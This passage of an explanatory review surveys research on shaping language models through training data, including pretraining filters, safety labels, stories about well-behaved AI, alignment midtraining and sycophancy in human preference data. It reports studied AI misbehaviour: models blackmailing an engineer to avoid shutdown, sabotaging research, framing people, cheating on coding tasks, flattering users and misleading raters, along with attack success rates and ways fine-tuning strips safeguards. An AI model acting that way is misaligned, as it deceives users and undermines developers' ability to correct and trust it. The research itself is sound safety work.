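Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training because the first stage, which needs little computation, handles most documents. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, because they preferred losing some harmless biology text to letting dangerous text through. This removed 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of midtraining documents.

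The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the original test by picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made another version in which the model never sees the options together.

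Filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended, though a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining lowered scores further. Filtering didn't measurably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The main advantage of filtering was that further training had more difficulty undoing it. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the suppression method, but it did not change what the filtered models knew about the dangerous subject.

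This protection is still limited. Anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the documents and tests they used cost an earlier team over $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much text a real attacker would need. Their test also measures recall of related facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

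Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model connected to a search engine could still discuss subjects missing from its training data. Adding the suppression method largely prevented models from using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack in the study.

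The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, then mixed the results into midtraining. Adding this false information to filtered models' training worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

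Filtering by whole documents is imprecise. An article about farming may contain one paragraph on a disease, and the filter has to keep or drop the entire article. Models can also learn from small fragments of text. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from short phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without damaging knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

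The classifier has to consider context, because a word like "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used Google's language model Gemma 2. They identified 600 patterns in its internal activity that correspond to medical subjects, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the classifier would learn to catch whole phrases. They trained a classifier much smaller than Gemma 2 on these labels and ran it over the pretraining text.

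Token filtering multiplies each token's log-probability in the pretraining objective by m, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other:

m₁ log p(x₁) + m₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + m₃ log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

The model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, Rathi and Radford also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it.

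For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less biology knowledge than document filtering. It also became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with the strict token filter, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. When asked to answer health questions in their own words, the filtered models often wrote fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering medical text out of a real model's training data would make the model useless for nurses' and patients' medical questions, and filtering out dangerous biology could similarly make a model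 less useful to legitimate researchers.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much retraining would restore the lost knowledge. In the largest model, restoring it took 13 times as many tokens after strict token filtering as after a leading method for removing knowledge from a pretrained model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with other models and a different comparison. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, so this protection weakens with scale, though more slowly than the protection from removing knowledge after pretraining.

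Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could learn to refuse medical questions. They used instruction tuning on examples in which medical questions were refused and ordinary ones were answered. The model trained with the strict token filter refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

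This seems to contradict the 4chan experiment, where clean text made correction harder. Rathi and Radford think the results differ because a filtered model only needs to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions. Toxic remarks often consist of familiar words, so the model has to distinguish how people use them. This could also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse everything in a subject missing from its training data, but would struggle to refuse only the dangerous part.

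### How safe text can lead to unsafe answers

Even a filter that makes no mistakes might not prevent harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of 10,000 compounds and 1,500 outcomes. Each compound, alone or with another, leads to outcomes that the researchers labeled safe or unsafe. The names sound medical but don't describe real drugs.

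The training text describes these links in two directions, from drug to outcome and from outcome to drug. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" is a warning that any patient might need. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful in this world because a would-be poisoner could use it to choose a drug. Sentences that go from a safe outcome to a drug, such as one naming a drug that lowers blood pressure, are harmless.

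Li and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text. They then used instruction tuning to teach the models to answer the permitted questions and refuse the harmful ones. Every model learned to refuse direct harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates, first for an attack on the finished model and then after further training on harmless examples.

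| Treatment of the pretraining text | Attack on the finished model | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sentences that go from an unsafe outcome to a drug | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite those sentences to describe the outcome as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every sentence about an unsafe outcome | near 0 | near 0 |
| Remove the harmful sentences and insert safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% |

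The model in the first row was trained on the warning that drug B leads to heart failure, but not on any sentence that went from heart failure to drug B. It had also learned from the safe outcomes how to work back from an outcome to a drug, so it could combine the two to answer the harmful question. A filter that checks one sentence at a time can't prevent this, because each sentence is harmless by itself.

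Removing every unsafe outcome prevented the harmful answers but cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.46 to 53.89 per cent. Part of this drop occurred because the test includes questions about the harmful effects of drugs, which the model had never read about. The loss still matters to a patient who wants to know whether two medicines are dangerous together. With the inserted judgements, accuracy was 75.00 per cent.

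O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter resembles the broader removal because it dropped whole documents on a subject, whether or not each sentence was dangerous, which may help explain why it worked. Their models didn't lose general ability in the same way, but most of their general tests covered subjects far from the removed text.

Because researchers know all the text the model was trained on, a small artificial test like MedSafetyWorld can show that a model trained on safe text can give unsafe answers, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. The training text repeats many of its links in 1,400 different wordings, whereas web pages seldom state dangerous facts so often or so clearly. Real questions are also harder to classify. A doctor may need to know which drugs cause heart failure, though MedSafetyWorld would count that question as harmful.

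### Inserting safety judgements into the text

Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in the last row of the table, is a form of data cleaning that mainly labels text instead of removing it. A program divides each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". The program inserts the label after the passage, along with the type of problem if there is one, and includes an end-of-text marker with each "unsafe" label. The model learns to predict these labels like any other words, so it learns to assess what it has just written and to stop if the label is "unsafe".

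Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They pretrained it on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then instruction-tuned it on part of the Tulu 3 data, including its safety examples, without any preference tuning. To find out which stage mattered, they also tested adding the judgements at only one stage. The table shows attack success rates as judged by another language model. The second kind of attack used two sets of harmful requests.

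| Where the judgements appeared | First attack | Second attack, set A | Second attack, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Instruction tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Judgements in the pretraining text did nothing to stop these attacks unless instruction tuning also included them. Including them only in instruction tuning brought most of the improvement, and adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining success rates by 40 to 80 per cent. The experiment therefore supports the view that developers can make a model safer without comparing answers, but not that they can rely on pretraining text alone. SafeLM, which is the same size, did little better on the first attack than the model with no judgements, with an attack success rate of 60.9 per cent.

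The safer model did nearly as well in other tests. Average scores on general knowledge and common sense were 46.8 per cent with the judgements at both stages and 47.6 without them. The model followed explicit instructions about equally well and was no more likely to refuse harmless requests. The judgements also made versions with 135 million to 4 billion parameters more resistant to attacks. But models that saw the judgements only in instruction tuning quickly got better at telling safe from unsafe text as their size increased. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models might need to label only the later part of the pretraining text.

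The method still depends on which text the classifier labels as safe. On standard tests, the classifier correctly identified 98 per cent of unsafe requests but only 63 per cent of safe ones. It was more accurate on answers, correctly identifying 91 per cent of unsafe ones and 96 per cent of safe ones.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. When the developer supervised further training and how people used the model, no attacks succeeded after training on harmless maths problems, and 7 per cent succeeded after training on harmful examples. Without those controls, the success rates rose to 20.75 and 79.5 per cent respectively. The method could therefore help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it wouldn't stop someone who downloads the model from making it uncensored.

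## Experiments that teach good conduct during pretraining

Filtering has worked less well against bad conduct than against dangerous knowledge, so several teams have tried to teach good conduct during pretraining. They label unwanted text, rewrite it, or add new text that shows how to behave. The experiments in this section test base models trained on such text. Most also test the models after instruction tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning, which gives some idea of whether teaching good conduct during pretraining works better than correcting a model afterwards.

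### Marking text as good or bad

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of using human preferences in pretraining, including the filter defined earlier. Their models had 124 million parameters, which was small even for the time, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Their three separate goals were to make models write less offensive text, reveal less personal information, and follow a style guide for code.

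The most successful method overall was conditional training. A program scores each sentence or line of code and puts a marker in front of it, which means "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model learns to predict the markers along with the text, so training increases

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where x₁ is the first sentence and c₁ is its marker. Whoever runs the model then starts it with the "good" marker, and it continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training.

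The invented question from the section on theory shows how this relates to filtering. In the training text, 50 per cent of the answers were correct, 30 per cent were a flattering error, and 20 per cent were "I do not know". Suppose the program marks only the error as bad. After the "good" marker, an ideal model would answer correctly 71 per cent of the time and say "I do not know" 29 per cent of the time, just as if a filter had removed every error. But unlike a model trained on filtered text, it has trained on the passages containing the errors and can learn other things from them.

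The classifier gave the ordinary model's output an average toxicity score of 0.0141, or about a 1.4 per cent chance that a sample was toxic. Conditional training reduced this to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. The conditionally trained model did slightly better than the ordinary one on a reading comprehension test, although its writing was a little less varied. The version trained on code solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary model.

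Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. But for personal information and code, it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did, as measured by how much their output differed from that of a much larger OpenAI model. Weighting each passage by exp(R/β), which in theory leads to the same kind of formula as preference tuning, reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Two methods with similar formulas can therefore give very different results in practice.

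These scores may make all the methods look better than they are, because the programs that scored the training text also scored the models' output. If the classifier missed some kind of offensive remark in the training text, it would also miss it in the output. Every method's scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of testing with prompts chosen to provoke bad output, though conditional training and filtering held up much better than ordinary pretraining.

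### Early marking compared with late marking

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it matters when feedback begins. They took ordinary models that had completed half or nine tenths of their pretraining, then used feedback for the remaining text. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013. The best late methods scored 0.0018 when they covered half the text and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The early model also took ten rounds of provocation to reach the score that a late-trained model reached after one.

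This seems to favour early teaching, but the late method wasn't RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in RLHF, but left out the results because they weren't competitive with simpler tuning. The poor results may reflect the difficulty of getting reinforcement learning to work on such small models more than a weakness in the method.

The models given feedback later also received it on less text, so the experiment changed both the timing and the amount of feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. Conditional training, like filtering, still relied on human preferences but applied them earlier.

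### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried a wider range of methods on SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used language models and a trained classifier to score web pages from 0, for the safest, to 5, for the most harmful. They then changed the training text in stages:

1. **Safest text only.** They kept only pages with a score of 0.
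2. **Rewritten text.** A small Llama model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the context and dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
3. **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests something else.
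4. **Moral education.** The Llama model turned these dialogues into articles like those on an educational website.
5. **Tags and guided decoding.** A program scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model would learn to associate the two. When the finished model writes, another program compares several possible continuations and drops the half that the model considers most likely to lead to the tag.

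The team instruction-tuned every version on data that included examples of refusals, then tuned it further on ordinary school maths problems. The table shows attack success rates after the maths tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
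| The same, plus tags and guided decoding | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Every later addition made the model safer, but guided decoding helps only when the developer controls how the model runs, so it would not protect a model that someone downloads and runs with ordinary decoding.

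The refusals make pretraining less distinct from instruction tuning, where dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request are usually used. Here the model learned from more of these dialogues and saw them earlier in training.

On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, SafeLM gave helpful answers more often than the model trained on raw text, so it did not become safer by refusing more harmless requests. It also did about as well as that model on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, the experiments on Safety Reflection Pretraining showed that its protection against attacks was limited.

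### Why every version looked safe at first

Before the maths tuning, all the versions had looked almost equally safe, with attack success rates near zero even for the model trained on raw text. This was because they had all just been trained on the same refusals, which teach a model to decline openly harmful requests like those in the tests.

Maini and colleagues cite earlier research finding that safety tuning mainly affects the first few words of a reply. A model may learn to open with an apology but still tend to continue harmful text once it has started. The maths problems contained neither harmful text nor refusals, and tuning on them made the model less likely to refuse. The differences caused by pretraining then became visible again.

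Those differences existed before any tuning, which testing only the finished assistant would not have shown. When the team gave base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, the attack success rate was 44 per cent for the ordinary model and 11 per cent for the safety-pretrained one.

The team also tried adding the warning tags only during instruction tuning. After the maths tuning, the attack success rate was about 30 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent when the tags had been in the pretraining text. This is good evidence that instruction tuning can be fragile. It is weaker evidence about preference tuning, which the team criticises but did not test. In the 4chan experiment, preference tuning lowered toxicity more than instruction tuning did.

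### When to introduce the safety material

Five members of the SafeLM team later studied when to introduce these interventions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, this time on 600 billion tokens. Some models received the rewritten text, refusals and moral education from the start. Others began with only safe text and received this material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, or never.

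With ordinary decoding, base models were safest when they first received the material 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining, and least safe when they never received it. Those starting points also did best after instruction tuning. After further tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20 per cent was best. With guided decoding, however, models were generally safest when the tags were present from the beginning, probably because the models had more time to learn which text the tags went with.

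Sam and colleagues think that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can make good use of safety lessons, but they have not tested this. An earlier start also means more safety material in total, but the amount alone can't explain the results, because the earliest start was not the best with ordinary decoding.

Models that had the material from the start showed no clear loss of ability. Their average accuracy across seven tests was 37.2 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for models trained on safe text alone. The difference was larger on trivia questions, at 12.7 against 6.0 per cent. Rewriting a page can preserve facts that a filter would remove, which may explain some of this gap.

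### Stories about well-behaved AI

SafeLM's lessons were about harmful requests from users. Tice and colleagues were concerned with harm an AI system might cause on its own initiative, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. Web text contains a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems do these things. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that an AI assistant behaves badly, and do the same.

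To test this, the team compared four models. Two were the 6.9-billion-parameter models introduced earlier, one trained without discussion of AI and the other with added documents about well-behaved AI. The third was trained on unfiltered text alone, and the fourth on unfiltered text plus invented documents about badly behaved AI. The added documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots, and usually explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

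The test had 4,174 multiple-choice questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one good action and one bad action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad action always offers some advantage, such as more power or a better chance of survival. The team based the added documents on 2,671 of these questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether the lessons would carry over to questions the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

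| Pretraining text | Questions used to write the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The result on the held-out questions matters because the team had written thousands of documents about situations like the one in each of the other questions. The bad examples had a small effect on those other questions and none on the held-out ones.

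A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action 50 per cent of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. The model may only have not learned a consistent pattern for how an AI should act. The low rates of bad choices after training on good examples are harder to explain by guessing, but choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests.

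### The same models after instruction tuning and DPO

The team then gave all four models nearly the same instruction tuning and DPO as Olmo 3 Instruct. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered data. The effect of the early training therefore lasted through preference tuning.

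The base model with good examples had also scored 9 per cent before any tuning, so on this test the added documents did more than instruction tuning and DPO together. Tuning made that model slightly worse in some comparisons. But the test favoured the documents, because they dealt with the same kinds of situation, while Olmo 3's safety examples mostly concern misuse by users. Preference tuning aimed at deception and power-seeking might have done much better.

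Unexpectedly, after tuning, the model trained on bad examples chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model, although still more often than the model trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise bad conduct, which made the conduct easier to correct through tuning, as in the 4chan experiment. But in some versions where the team added the bad examples later in training, the models remained worse after tuning.

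Good examples also worked when they were added late. The team added them only during midtraining in one version, and only in a final extra billion tokens of training in another. After tuning, the model trained on them throughout chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time in this comparison, and the model trained on them only at the end did so 15.2 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model without repeating the expensive part of pretraining.

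The average score across seven tests of ability fell from 49 per cent for the unfiltered model to 45 per cent with good examples throughout, and to 47 per cent when they came late. Tice and colleagues call this alignment tax of 2 to 4 percentage points minor, but it varied between tests. With good examples throughout, accuracy on simple science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. Late examples mostly avoided that loss but lowered the score on exam questions from 53 to 47 per cent. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

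### A larger trial at OpenAI

Korbak, who led the 2023 experiments, also led a larger trial of these documents at OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither.

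All three models then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other reasoning questions. They had no safety training, so they resembled uncensored models more than ordinary assistants, and the researchers could see the effect of the documents without interference from refusals taught later.

On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in that study, and all three models chose the good action more often than the original models had.

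The effect mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In chat, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The good examples helped more in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, but the bad examples helped more on a test of concern for people's wellbeing. When the models carried out tasks by themselves, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

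OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject may matter more than whether the AI in the documents behaves well, because either kind could help a model learn what counts as misconduct. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents and improved conduct on most of the chat tests, even though it rewarded only correct answers. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from more documents, different documents or an earlier start, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a good score on the original questions predicts a model's behavior in real use.

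### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

Anthropic got better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a problem the company had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where a model worked on its own with tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary RLHF on conversations and included almost no tasks that involved using tools. They think that when the model was given such a task, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. In a related test, the same model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

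Anthropic then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations, so the model had applied what it learned to a new situation. The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in the OpenAI trial. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

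Late tuning also worked, but the choice of examples made a large difference. The table shows how often the tuned model misbehaved, on average, across three scenarios with an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Instruction tuning | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons for resisting | about 3% |
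| A larger set of these examples with reasons | about 1% |

The best examples were less like the test: a user faces a moral dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples about resisting temptation, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. So instruction tuning can teach lessons that carry over to new situations. These examples did depend on earlier training, though, because an existing Claude model wrote them and revised them to fit the constitution.

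One result supports the critics of preference tuning. Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the examples of resisting temptation, and this worked even less well than selecting them with a language model told to reject any misconduct. They think the reward model poorly captured how an AI should behave in such scenarios. A reward model trained on ordinary conversations may be unable to score other kinds of conduct accurately.

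The team also found that models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from questions and answers containing the same information. The researchers think that training a model to give answers it hasn't learned from documents may teach it that assistants make things up. This resembles the earlier finding that instruction tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination. Documents may therefore be a better way to tell a model what its values should be, while examples may be a better way to teach it to act on them.

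### How easily later training can undo the lessons

Early documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models can develop different values after identical alignment tuning if they first train on documents describing different values. This would be useful to developers because no set of examples can cover every situation.

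Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* but showed that it can be fragile. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter giving priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent runs. Another set described dispatchers that always choose the cheapest crew. The largest model had 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of these documents and ordinary text.

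The team then tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents determined which rule each model learned from examples that fitted both.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite rule. The first model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46 per cent of the time. Yet when the researchers asked the first model about its values, it endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on such questions would not have noticed the change.

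This is a serious problem for developers who hope to build in good values early and then train freely for other skills. Real tuning data contains hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources, and some of them probably reward conduct the developer doesn't want. The effect works in both directions, though, so a few well-chosen examples might correct a bad lesson from pretraining.

The documents also only partly taught rules that the tuning examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents that covered all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing any AI following them. In an experiment with an invented programming language,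 tuning on some of the rules made the models less likely to follow the others.

The kind of later training also mattered. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, and the models did not reason in writing first, models trained on charter documents ended up behaving almost the same as models trained on unrelated text. All these tasks were artificial, and the team usually trained only one model for each condition. Companies may also have better methods that they haven't published. Even so, the experiments are a more direct test than the multiple-choice questions of the larger claim that early lessons will guide a model where later training doesn't cover a situation or teaches the wrong behavior.

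### An addition to later tuning

Most of these researchers present early teaching as a supplement to later tuning. Tice and colleagues call it a complement and warn developers not to assume it can make a system safe by itself. Anthropic combines documents with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports that each reduces misconduct. Maini and colleagues are more critical of late training and describe their models as "natively safe", but they too used instruction tuning with refusals.

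Late training may also generalize more broadly than its critics expect. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved conduct on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. The paper is a company's account of its own method, as Anthropic's is. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model with the same amount of training.

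Early teaching also doesn't remove human preferences from a model, and it often adds the preferences of earlier models. Tuned models wrote SafeLM's refusals, the stories about well-behaved AI and the documents about Claude's constitution. The same technique can teach values that are more disputed than a rule against blackmail. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, uses it to train models to show compassion for animals. A user who disagrees with such a lesson may find it harder to detect than a refusal, because it can influence an answer without any sign that the developer taught it.

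## Studies of human raters: what people prefer, and whose preferences count

Preference tuning assumes that the answers raters choose are the better ones. If raters often choose a pleasing or convincing answer over a true one, tuning can make a model more pleasing and convincing but no more accurate. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying raters' choices and what models learn from them. Nearly all the models in these studies are preference-tuned, though the opinion surveys also cover base models. The data cleaning discussed here applies to preference data, not pretraining text.

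### Agreeable wrong answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2, for sycophancy, or agreement at the expense of accuracy. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

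Human feedback had shaped all five assistants, but the researchers did not test the base versions, so these results can't show where the habit came from. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which fitted the user's beliefs better. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, and was right for 71 per cent of new pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthful answers also had an advantage, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

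Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. They compared three kinds of answer: one that agreed persuasively, one that corrected the user without explanation, and one that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

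The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how much raters prefer flattery, because the bare corrections gave no details and a rater might reasonably want some. The agreeable answers were also unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 versions. On the other hand, the crowd workers were judging someone else's misconception, and a user who held it might be more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with it.

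Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed too.

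The reward model also did better when the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers. Part of the problem was therefore the user preferences the reward model inferred, which developers can change without giving up preference tuning.

### Newer measurements of sycophancy

Sycophancy remained a problem after 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it. But agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. To separate these cases, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to classify each user's claim as valid or invalid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On a test set of 299 examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of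 most human labellers 92 per cent of the time.

They applied this method to three sets of human choices. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column covers only invalid claims about morals or personal relationships.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
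|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak on average and often largest where the user was right, which is evidence against the idea that raters reward flattery everywhere. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement. The three groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so nationality alone can't explain the contrast.

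A weak preference can still matter after tuning, as the worked example in the theory section showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general, even if the raters had good reasons for each choice.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't guarantee candour, because the judge can introduce the same bias. The Meta team selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often, a modest effect given that the values were chosen to produce it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate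 agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Raters misled by tuned models

Raters may also choose a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They used two tasks with known right answers:

- **Reading.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
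- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with experience of the Python programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

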